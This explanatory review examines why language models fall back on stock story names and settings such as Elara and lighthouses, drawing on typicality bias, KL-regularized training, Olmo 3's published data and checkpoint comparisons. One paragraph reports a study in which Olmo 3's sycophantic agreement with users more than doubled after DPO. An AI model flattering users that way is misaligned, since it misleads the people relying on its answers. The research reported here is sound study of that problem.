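Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. They then computed the likelihood of each answer under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used a regression to estimate how well the difference in likelihood predicted which answer was rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

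Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give the clearer or more complete one a higher probability. In that case, part of the estimated α would reflect real quality.

The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* describes a second check with the same problem. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and on which of four preference datasets was used. That is more often than chance, but base models would produce the same result if they assigned higher probability to better writing. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, so those judgements provide little evidence about human psychology.

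The exponent of 6.7 in the table comes from α = 0.57 and β = 0.1. That calculation is valid as an illustration for one-token answers but not for stories, because the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the complete answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 500-token story, the average is the total divided by 500. If raters respond to the average, α must also be divided by 500, and the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 500), or about 1.01. The tilt towards predictable text would then be almost too small to notice in stories of that length. Applied to the five names, this exponent would raise Elias from 30% to 30.1%.

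The effect returns when β is much smaller. At β = 0.001, the exponent for a 500-token story would be about 2.1, which would raise the probability of the most likely name in the five-name example from 30% to 41%. The same measurement is therefore compatible with either almost no sharpening of stories or a good deal, depending on the penalty and the length.

HelpSteer also consists of general assistant answers, and raters may respond to predictability differently in fiction, where a surprising sentence may be the best line in the story rather than an error. A usable estimate would need pairs of stories of similar quality and length. It would also have to distinguish the base model, which measures typicality, from the reference model in the KL penalty, which has usually been through SFT. If SFT has already made the name Elias more common, the two models give it different probabilities and the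 single exponent no longer holds.

The model applies most directly to very short answers, such as the name Marcus Chen in Voss's test, because the total and the average differ little over two or three tokens. If one name had a probability of 60% and its only rival had 40%, an exponent of 6.7 would raise the favourite to about 94%. But a strong reward advantage or a lopsided SFT set could have produced Marcus Chen just as well.

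### Collapse as a property of the objective

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to raters' judgements, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the training objective in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that whether the KL penalty preserves variety depends on its weight, β, on the differences in reward and on the reference model's probabilities. At common settings, they find, even a model that fully optimises the objective produces little variety. This disputes the common view, expressed by Rafailov and colleagues, that the penalty keeps outputs diverse and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

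Their main example uses β = 0.001, which they describe as common. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimum makes the higher-scoring answer exp(100) times as likely, a number with 44 digits. Stories rarely get exactly the same score, so with β this small, almost all the probability would go to the few stories that the reward model rates highest. This would happen even if the raters had no preference for typical writing, because any consistent difference in score is enough.

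When rewards are equal, however, the reward terms in the formula cancel, and the answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If Elias was 30 times as likely as Dolores before training, he is still 30 times as likely afterwards. This training raises the total share of good answers without making the rarer ones more likely relative to the common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure of diversity, though here the objective only preserves a concentration that earlier training created.

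One paper tested the equal-reward case by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. The paper presents this as support for the theory, but under the formula's optimum, equal rewards preserve the original odds between 1 and 2. A complete collapse to 1 would fit that optimum only if 2 was almost impossible to begin with, and no run should have settled on 2.

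The learning process probably explains why a model can come to favor one of two equally good answers. The answer that comes up more often gets more of the upward adjustments, which make it come up more often still. A small initial lead or a lucky streak can grow in this way.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune. Its proposed remedy is to divide the reward for an outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that a common outcome receives less reward each time it appears.

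The evidence from creative requests is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat requests, using a reward model as the scorer, then tested it on requests with many possible answers. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard RL method and to 3.88 with another, but both differences were well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, a slight narrowing compared with the collapse in the test with 1 and 2, while variety in wording increased. A modified reward, which gives good answers extra credit for being unlikely under the reference model, raised the average number of distinct kinds to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty.

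Part of the reason may be that real training runs stop long before the optimum. A model that still produces four kinds of answer is far from odds of exp(100) to 1. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio between them enters the formula. A β of 0.001 is a weak penalty if typical stories differ by 0.1 in score, and a fairly strong one if they differ by 0.0005.

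In 2024 Xiao and colleagues made an older version of the argument about opinions, asking whether a trained model would give answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. With β = 1 and a perfect reward model, the optimally trained model's probabilities are proportional to the raters' preferences multiplied by the reference model's probabilities. If raters prefer a lighthouse to a bakery by 60 to 40 and the reference model picks the lighthouse 90% of the time, the trained model picks it 93% of the time. The trained model would match the raters' 60 to 40 split only if the reference model picked both equally often. If the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, neither does the trained model, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

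Researchers looked for extreme differences in probability between paired answers in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found them in most pairs. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every additional token makes a text less probable. Two stories about the same lighthouse can differ enormously in probability because one is a paragraph longer, so these extreme ratios don't show that a model strongly favours a particular setting.

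Developers keep the reference model, despite the habits it passes on, because it also keeps the output readable. Xiao and colleagues showed this when they tried to remove it. The simplest version of their alternative objective rewarded variety without keeping the model close to its earlier version. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step, rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under the ordinary method. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of meaningless texts that the new objective did not exclude, and their final method brings the reference model back to exclude them.

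### Observations that would separate the explanations

These explanations all use the same formula and could all be true at once, but they require different conditions. Typicality bias matters only if raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good stories, and only if β is small enough that this preference still has an effect after it is divided by the story's length. A reward advantage requires a scorer that favours the element or something that accompanies it. The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues applies to any rewards, provided that score differences are large compared with β and training continues long enough. Preference collapse requires a reference model whose probabilities are already lopsided.

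In the test with 1 and 2, a program supplied the reward, so no rater's taste could have caused the collapse. A model can therefore lose its variety without typicality bias, though that bias may still be an important cause in stories, where human preferences shape the scores.

Comparing the odds of many names before and after the scored stages would be more informative. One could fix an opening such as "The keeper's name was" and record the probability of every name that might follow, which is simpler than comparing whole stories. If scoring has no effect on names, the odds between any two names stay the same. Under typicality bias, all the odds should be raised to roughly the same power. If that power is 2, for example, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. A reward advantage would break this pattern by making particular names more or less likely regardless of how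 common they were.

Lucky streaks in the random draws during training would also enlarge existing leads and could be mistaken for typicality bias. Repeating the training with different draws would help distinguish the two, because a bias in the preference data should produce the same favourites every time, while chance should sometimes produce different ones. Changing β alone would help less, since a smaller β strengthens both typicality bias and reward advantages. A better experiment would keep β fixed and retrain on preference pairs in which the two stories are equally probable under the base model. Any sharpening caused by typicality bias should then largely disappear, and any that remains would need another explanation.

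Outsiders can run these comparisons on Olmo 3 but not on Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their developers do not release the versions that existed before the scoring.

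## Default story elements compared with the training text

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's training data, so anyone can check how often the model's default story elements occur in it. Hamilton and Mimno did this for the 11 core words that dominate their 20,000 stories. They compared how often each word appears in the models' stories, in human fiction, and in Olmo's pretraining and post-training data. If models reproduced the overall word frequencies of their training text, the rates would be similar.

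### Counting the words

For human fiction, Hamilton and Mimno used 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 (about 287 million words) and 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Most of Olmo's 3.9 billion pretraining documents are not fiction, so they trained a classifier to find the ones that are. It also found 78,958 stories in the post-training data. In a test on books, the classifier identified 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not. Errors of that size can't produce the largest differences in the table, which gives occurrences per million words, though the classifier may do worse on chatbot conversations.

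| Word | Novels | Forum stories | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
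| mayor | 28 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 96 |

The name Elias appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels. Elara is so rare in the novels that its rate rounds to zero, and it appears in only three of the 272,600 forum stories. These figures rule out the simplest form of copying, in which a model uses names and settings as often as human authors do.

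It is fairer to compare Olmo's data with Olmo's own stories than with the average over four models, because Gemini wrote most of the Elias stories and GPT most of the Mara stories. Olmo's stories contain Elias 17 times as often as the post-training stories do, Elara 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often. But "conductor" is rarer in Olmo's stories than in its post-training data, so training doesn't make every word on the list more common.

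The name Elara and the lighthouse setting also become more common at different stages. Elara is 90 times as frequent in the post-training stories as in web fiction, so much of its rise occurs there. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as frequent in those stories as in web fiction, and nearly all of its rise occurs between the post-training stories and Olmo's output. The name and the setting may therefore need different explanations.

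Word counts can also mislead when the prompts supply the words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-trained versions of Meta's Llama and found that the trained version used "radar" 2,590% more often. The models were continuing medical abstracts, several of which discussed radar, and only the trained version stayed on that topic, so the increase did not reflect a general preference for the word. The generated stories avoid this problem because the prompt "Write a story" doesn't mention a lighthouse, but users' requests may well have supplied some of the names in the post-training data.

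Not finding a word in the training text is also weak evidence that the text played no part. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) was an earlier attempt to explain why ChatGPT overuses 21 words in scientific abstracts. It found no evidence that training data were responsible, but concluded that they probably do influence a model's word choice.

### The shares in SFT, DPO and RL data

At least one core word appears in 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%. The share is 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the RL data. The counts of stories with core words in the three stages add up to 3,010, and the paper doesn't account for the other 43. Hamilton and Mimno point out that the stories with core words make up less than one in a million of all the documents Olmo saw. That comparison makes the influence of these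 stories seem more surprising than it is, since most of the other documents have nothing to do with answering a request for a story.

Containing a core word is also a weak test, since a story about a corrupt mayor counts even if it isn't set near the sea. In the forum collection, the shares for the 11 words add up to 1.4%, so at most 1.4% of those human stories contain any of them. The SFT share is about twice that. But longer stories are more likely to contain any given word, and the paper doesn't report how long the post-training stories are.

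The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% seems to come from a single dataset, so it probably doesn't show that the later stages favour lighthouse stories. Two sources, a set of instruction-following prompts and a general mix, have names that match Olmo's RL data, and together they contain 3,401 stories, almost exactly the RL total. Core words appear in 20.4% of the stories in the instruction-following set but in only 1.9% of those in the general mix, which is below the SFT share.

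According to Ettinger and colleagues, the RL data consist of prompts, some with a reference answer, and unlike the SFT data, they contain no stories for the model to imitate. A prompt that mentions a lighthouse will lead to more lighthouse stories during training, but that doesn't mean those stories score higher than others.

For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answers. DPO trains on the difference between the accepted and the rejected answer, so the 8.0% doesn't show whether training favored stories with a core word or disfavored them. If 8% of accepted stories contain a core word, DPO will tend to make such stories more common when the rejected share is 2%, and rarer when it is 20%. The rejected answers are public, so someone could quickly count those too.

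Results from Olmo suggest how much the rejected answers matter. For the reasoning version's DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues took the accepted answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. When they trained an early version of Olmo to imitate only the accepted answers, its average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with the rejected ones, it rose to 72.9.

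DPO can also strengthen a habit that a search of its data might miss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement that flatters the user) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RL. As its title indicates, the paper attributes this to data that were neutral on sycophancy. Names might behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a word's count in the accepted answers measures its effect.

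### Frequency after an open request

A more basic problem is that the comparison should use how often a name appears in an assistant's answers to open-ended requests, rather than its overall frequency. A name can be common in those answers but rare in the data as a whole.

Suppose a post-training set contains 80,000 stories. For 79,000 of them, the user's request specified a premise or characters, and 100 of these stories include a character named Elara. The other 1,000 answer open requests such as "write a story", and 300 of these include an Elara. The name then appears in 0.5% of all the stories but in 30% of the answers to open requests. A model that fitted these data perfectly would use the name in 30% of its answers to "write a story", 60 times the overall rate. This example involves no scoring, yet its gap is about as large as the one between Olmo's data and its output.

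Voss's test of Claude shows that context can strongly affect which name a model chooses. When asked to name a spaceship pilot, Claude chose Kira Voss 31 times out of 100 and Kira Vance 19 times. It named every software developer Marcus Chen. The frequency of "Kira" in all English text would not predict either result well.

The published counts limit how far copying of this kind could explain Olmo's stories. The SFT data contain 2,092 stories with a core word. Suppose Olmo uses a core word in 88.3% of its answers to open requests, the average for the four models. For copying to account for that rate, 88.3% of the SFT stories that follow open requests would also have to contain a core word. Even if all 2,092 stories followed open requests, the data could then contain at most about 2,370 such requests, or 3.4% of their stories. If only half did, the limit would be about 1,180.

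Numbers that low are possible because many of the requests behind the data ask for fan fiction or role-play with named characters. Hamilton and Mimno don't report which requests their core stories answered, but they have released the documents' identifiers. One could take all the requests that ask for a story without specifying anything else and count how many of the answers include a lighthouse. If about half did, copying would be enough to explain the lighthouse. If 2% did, something in training would have to make lighthouses many times more common.

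The search of the pretraining text has the same problem, because its rate for web fiction averages over very different kinds of writing. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to score about 13 million passages from Dolma, an earlier open collection of training text, for features such as conflict, a character's inner life and a sense of place. These features varied considerably with the source, topic and format. The study did not count names or settings, but its results suggest that a lighthouse could be common in one kind of web story, such as short tales for children, and very rare across web fiction as a whole.

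### Whether sharpening fits the counts

Typicality bias would favour whatever is already likely by raising all the probabilities to the same power. Olmo's three core names fit that pattern surprisingly well. In the post-training stories, Elara is 2.0 times as frequent as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as frequent as Mara. In Olmo's stories, these ratios are 7.4 and 10.5. Raising the post-training ratios to the power of 2.7 gives roughly 7 and 11.

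Three names provide only two independent ratios, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Hamilton and Mimno also selected the names for being common in models' stories, so a name frequent in the data but rare in the output would not be on the list. The pattern does not hold for the other words. "Mayor" is nearly three times as frequent as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, but "lighthouse" is seven times as frequent as "mayor" in Olmo's stories. Even a perfect fit could be due to chance during RL rather than raters' taste.

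The order is reversed in web fiction, where Mara is the most frequent of the three names and Elara the least. Sharpening those frequencies would have made Mara the favourite and almost eliminated Elara. If typicality bias produced Olmo's preference for Elara, the name must already have been likely in response to an open request, either in the base model or after SFT.

Word counts can't settle that, because the typicality account is about the probabilities a base model assigns. Testing it would require the probabilities that Olmo's base model gives the names Elara, Elias and Mara after an open-ended request, but Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished models.

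The mathematics also fits Olmo's last stage, RL, less well than it fits the standard method. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from this stage, a step they describe as common practice. They limit the size of each update and end the run after a set number of steps, but there is no penalty weight from which to calculate how far this stage should sharpen a preference for a name.

### Stories written by other models

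Elara is much more common in the post-training stories than in web fiction, which suggests that Olmo 3 inherited the name from other models. Other companies' models wrote most of the post-training answers for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, which Hamilton and Mimno sampled. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 for the chat examples in SFT and Alibaba's QwQ-32B for the examples that tested precise instructions. If these models already favoured the name, Olmo would have learned it by imitating them. However, some of the Elaras may have come from users' requests, and the published counts don't separate those from the ones the models introduced.

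If Elias spread through WildChat, the habit of using the name goes back to GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, which wrote the answers in those conversations. Hamilton told 404 Media that most models descend from GPT-3.5, because developers train on text that other companies' models wrote.

Olmo's reasoning version, at least, can't have picked up Elias directly from ChatGPT's answers, because Ettinger and colleagues took only the requests from WildChat and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. ChatGPT's Elias stories would have had to influence R1 first, which outsiders can't check because DeepSeek's training data aren't public. Elias was also rare in WildChat. The name appears in 166 conversations, or 0.017% of the total, compared with 0.018% of the human stories on the Reddit forum. Many WildChat conversations aren't stories, so the rate among its stories must be higher, but Elias would still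 be rare even if that rate were ten times as high.

It is also unclear exactly which data Hamilton and Mimno searched. They found 59,276 stories derived from WildChat, which would be 71% of the 83,054 WildChat examples in the small reasoning model's SFT data. That share seems unlikely. The classifier may have labelled many ordinary chats as fiction, or the search may have included the SFT data for the version of Olmo without reasoning, which contain 302,406 WildChat examples according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Several source names refer to R1 or QwQ, so the search did include the reasoning data.

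The best evidence that a name can pass from one model to another concerns Elena Rodriguez, Claude's default character name before Elena Vasquez. Brzozowski and Chung first came across the name while testing a method that exaggerates the difference between a fine-tuned model's probabilities and the original's, which brings out text that the fine-tuning added. "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing in the output of models fine-tuned on five unrelated subjects. Claude had written the training text for all five and had used the name in each.

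That shows a name passing from a known source to a known recipient. The method deliberately magnifies whatever the fine-tuning added, so the result doesn't show that the new models would choose Elena Rodriguez when asked for a story. Whether such a name becomes a default depends on how many of the examples contain it and how the later stages affect its use.

Model-written text on the web can also end up in training data. 404 Media reports that Elias Thorne has appeared as the author or hero of books on Amazon, and Brzozowski and Chung found one website that presents Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as volcano experts and another that lists them as faculty. Future pretraining text will probably include such pages. They can't have started the pattern, though, because a model had to use the names often before people published its output.

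The evidence for inheritance is weaker for Claude, Gemini and GPT. Hamilton and Mimno write that all current models have probably been trained on preference data containing the core words, but they examined only Olmo's data. Since the other companies don't publish theirs, the claim is based on the similarity of the stories, which could have other causes.

### Avoiding copyrighted characters and adult content

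The speculation that the lighthouse is the safest subject left to a trained model draws on Hamilton and Mimno's analysis of the post-training stories. They sorted them into ten topics using a statistical model of which words occur together. Fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons dominated. On close reading, they also found crude humour and adult content. Lighthouse stories appeared across the topics but were most concentrated in generic fiction.

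Removing unsuitable stories would not be enough unless they made up nearly all of the data. Core stories are 3.9% of the total. If training removed only unsuitable stories and left the proportions among the rest unchanged, it would have to remove 92% of all stories for core stories to make up half of what remained. The paper doesn't give the share of stories that contain copyrighted characters or adult content, but 92% would be remarkably high. For the hypothesis to work, scoring must also favour the lighthouse over other harmless stories, such as one about a bus driver or a school play.

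Open requests rarely produce fan fiction, partly because people who want a story about a cartoon character usually name the character. Those stories are common in the data but follow specific requests, so a model that has learned this pattern will write them when asked and otherwise write something else. This can happen without any training against fan fiction.

At one stage, Olmo's developers reduced how often borrowed characters appeared, in order to balance the data. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general chat samples for RL, Ettinger and colleagues found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki, 1,243 of Monika, 1,076 of Sayori and 957 of Yuri, all characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Almost every other character appeared 60 times or fewer. The team capped every character at 10 appearances, which would have limited an Elara as well. The cap applied to the RL prompts and did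 not remove the SFT stories.

One small result does favour the safety hypothesis. Of the sources Hamilton and Mimno list, WildGuardMix, a set of safety examples, has the highest share of stories containing a core word, at 22.8%. A model might well respond to an improper story request with a gentle story about a village baker. But the set has only 101 stories, so the figure represents 23 of them, and nobody has reported the requests that led to those stories.

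A better test would compare the scores of paired harmless stories that differ only in whether they contain a lighthouse. If scorers rated them equally, avoiding unsafe material could still have narrowed the range of stories, but it would not explain why lighthouses became the most common setting.

### Names from games and science fiction

Brzozowski and Chung summarise two attempts to trace individual names to particular sources. The journalist Max Read suggests that Elara Voss combines Lilian Voss from *World of Warcraft* with Elara Dorne from *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. Guillaume Laforge, writing about Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, traces Thorne to science-fiction datasets on the website Kaggle, where "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times across 26 book descriptions.

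Resemblances are easy to find when one can search all of popular culture. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) made similar suggestions about an earlier generation of stories, linking inventors named Amelia in GPT-4's stories to the aviator Amelia Earhart and characters named Eliza to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Both links are plausible, but thousands of other people have been called Amelia. A proposed origin can be tested only if it predicts something else, such as the model also producing the surname Dorne, or using Elara far more in space adventures than in village tales.

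Laforge's proposal is more specific because it includes a count. Confirming it would still require evidence that those book descriptions were in the training data and that the name was common in the relevant context. If the descriptions date from after the arrival of chatbots, a model may have written them, and the count would be another result of models' habit of using the name. Brzozowski and Chung add that Laforge's count covers only the surname, while Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always used the full name Aris Thorne. They suspect that training made the combination much more common in the model's output than in the source.

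Olmo's data allow a rough check on whether the name Elara came from the *Star Wars* character. References to that character would mostly appear in game guides and discussions, which belong to the non-fiction part of the pretraining text, where the name occurs only 0.4 times per million words. The first model to use the name could have learned it from a game, but Olmo's post-training stories were a much richer source for Olmo.

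### Estimating the effect of individual examples

Counting a word in the training text can show that the model had a chance to learn it, but not which examples led the model to use it. Some Elara stories may have had almost no effect on Olmo's answers to open requests. A story about an old clockmaker in a harbour town might have made Olmo more likely to write about lighthouses, even without mentioning one.

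Influence functions are a method for estimating such effects. They ask how much a particular output would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. Let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "Elara" at a chosen point in a story, and let L(z) be the model's loss on training example z. The estimated influence of z is

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ means the list of slopes that describe how a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and H describes how the slopes of the total training loss change. The influence is positive if learning from z would shift the parameters toward making "Elara" more likely. Ranking all the SFT examples by influence would show which ones contributed most to the name, whether or not they contained it.

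The calculation is difficult because H is so large, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation that made it feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared an idea with the output but little of its wording, a connection that a word count would miss.

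An influence score estimates the effect of a very small change in a training example's weight. If 300 examples each raised the logarithm of Elara's probability by 0.002, the total would be 0.6, and removing them all should divide the probability by about 1.8. That assumes the effects add up, which they may not when many of the examples are interchangeable. The method also suits SFT better than RL, because in RL the model learns from answers it writes during training, and a published dataset of prompts doesn't contain those answers. For Olmo's SFT data, one could check the ranking by retraining the model without the highest-ranked examples and counting how many of its new stories still have an Elara.

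## The same model compared before and after each training stage

Another way to explain a default is to find the training stage at which it appeared. Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A researcher can send the same requests to the checkpoints saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL and compare the answers. If lighthouses appeared in 2% of the stories after SFT and 50% after DPO, something about the DPO stage must have caused the increase. The main published comparisons, however, measure how varied a model's answers are and don't count particular names or settings.

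Early work linked reduced variety to the training stages that use human preferences. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RL from human feedback made summaries less varied, though Skobelev and colleagues note that the study found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that described different kinds of author. The newest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was the most repetitive. Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of the kind of author described.

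Hamilton suspected that OpenAI had overdone the alignment training, but the three models were separate products, and none was a base model. One of the two older models had already been through RL from human feedback, yet a topic analysis found no coherent topic in most of its stories. Later researchers compared successive checkpoints of a single model and found that much of the narrowing happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before training uses any scores.

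### Measures of variety and how they go wrong

The most detailed comparison is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They had each checkpoint write 16 answers to every prompt, and their main measure uses embeddings:

variety = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings of two answers, and the average covers all 120 pairs. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so 16 identical answers have a variety of 0. Unrelated answers have a variety close to 1.

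The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It is 1 for 16 identical stories, 16 for 16 unrelated ones, and 2 for eight copies each of two unrelated stories. Karouzos and colleagues also count the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the answers and divide by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce.

Length can distort a count of this kind. A 100-word story might contain 70 different words and a 1,000-word story by the same writer 350, so the share of distinct words falls from 70% to 35%. Dividing the count by the number expected from random draws barely helps with single words. A thousand random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give about 995 different words, because random draws seldom repeat, whereas real stories repeat words like "the" and "and" constantly.

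Nonsense can inflate the embedding measure. Suppose a model writes four lighthouse stories, and the distance between any two of them is 0.2. If one story is replaced with garbled text at a distance of 0.9 from the others, three pairs remain at 0.2 and three rise to 0.9. The average distance rises from 0.2 to 0.55, although the model has produced no new story.

Something similar happened with code. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at 0.411 for Olmo 3's base model and 0.117 for the final reasoning version. Nearly all of the base model's extra variety came from programs that didn't work, since the variety among its correct programs was only 0.123.

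In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model gives a valid answer and how evenly it covers the valid answers. For example, a model that splits its valid answers equally among five US states covers 10% of the 50, regardless of how many invalid answers it also gives. The researchers found that raising the temperature spreads probability over more valid answers but moves even more probability to invalid ones.

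Stories have no such list of valid answers, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues used another model to judge them. They also forced a Qwen model to follow the story opening "In" with very unlikely next words. Two of the eleven printed examples, which begin "In Eco-Station" and "In cartoons", have a character called Elara. An embedding measure would probably treat these as different stories, so a default name can persist even when variety looks high.

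### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code and 500 prompts from the WritingPrompts forum. All the checkpoints descend from the same base model, by three routes:

- Think is the reasoning version. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and DPO and RL followed.
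- Instruct answers without written reasoning. Its SFT began from the Think checkpoint after SFT, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from several sources. DPO and RL followed here too.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for different kinds of task.

On average across the 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RL. Instruct lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RL. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that narrow SFT data cause a steep early loss, while broader data shift the sharpest drop to DPO.

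Instruct's largest drop in variety during its own training came at DPO, after a larger loss that it inherited from Think. Its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's variety left. SFT raised that to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. Comparing the SFT model directly with the base model makes SFT look like the larger drop, because that comparison includes the loss inherited from Think.

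On the story prompts, SFT accounts for most of the loss in both versions:

| Checkpoint | Average distance between stories | Effective number of stories (out of 16) | Distinct token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| Think after RL | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 |
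| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Instruct after RL | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 |

The first SFT stage lowered the average distance by 0.300, while DPO and RL together lowered it by 0.041 in Think and 0.074 in Instruct. If scoring were the main reason Olmo's stories resemble each other, DPO and RL should have lowered the distance more.

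A small drop in the average difference between stories can still hide a large change in one default. Suppose that stories after SFT differ by 0.24 on average and almost none has a lighthouse. After DPO, half of them have one, and two lighthouse stories differ by only 0.12. A quarter of all pairs now consist of two lighthouse stories, so the average falls only to 0.21, which is about as far as it fell in Think's DPO stage. The figures therefore can't rule out that DPO made lighthouses common. Ruling that out would require counting lighthouses at each checkpoint.

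The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction from the other two. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that post-trained models express similar content in more varied words. But a base model that rambles or keeps repeating a phrase would also have a low share of distinct sequences. A judge model preferred the final versions' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so some of the base model's variety may come from text that few readers would accept as a story. The paper compares average lengths across tasks but doesn't show whether the base model's stories were longer than the others.

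### The number of models behind the SFT answers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss of variety to its SFT answers coming from only two models. As support, they report that Instruct's SFT, which had broader sources, recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. They advise developers who want varied output to collect answers from many different models.

The advice is sensible, but the experiment changed more than the number of models. Instruct's SFT also removed the written reasoning, added examples of software function calls, and retrained a model that had already narrowed. The source models the paper names, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all come from one company, so their range is limited. On the story prompts, the recovery was only 12% of what Think's SFT had removed.

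Taking SFT answers from more models would also help only if those models had different habits. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Olmo all write about lighthouses, so answers from all four would probably teach a new model to write about them too, though it might learn a wider range of names. A direct test would train copies of the same starting checkpoint on answers from one, two and ten models, using the same requests and the same number of examples each time.

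Karouzos and colleagues also claim that the composition of the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up. Think kept 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct kept 34%, and on stories the two finished with almost the same variety, at 0.199 and 0.202. But Instruct is partly descended from Think, and its DPO used the same pool of prompts. Two models this closely related might well finish at a similar level even if there is no general lower limit. A model whose SFT used only human-written stories, for example, might keep much more variety.

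RL doesn't always narrow a model. The RL-Zero versions kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety, and virtually all of it on stories. But the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, the training included no reward for creative writing, so it put little pressure on the stories to change. The researchers also suggest that removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, may help to preserve variety, but Think's RL had no KL penalty either, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero stayed so much more varied.

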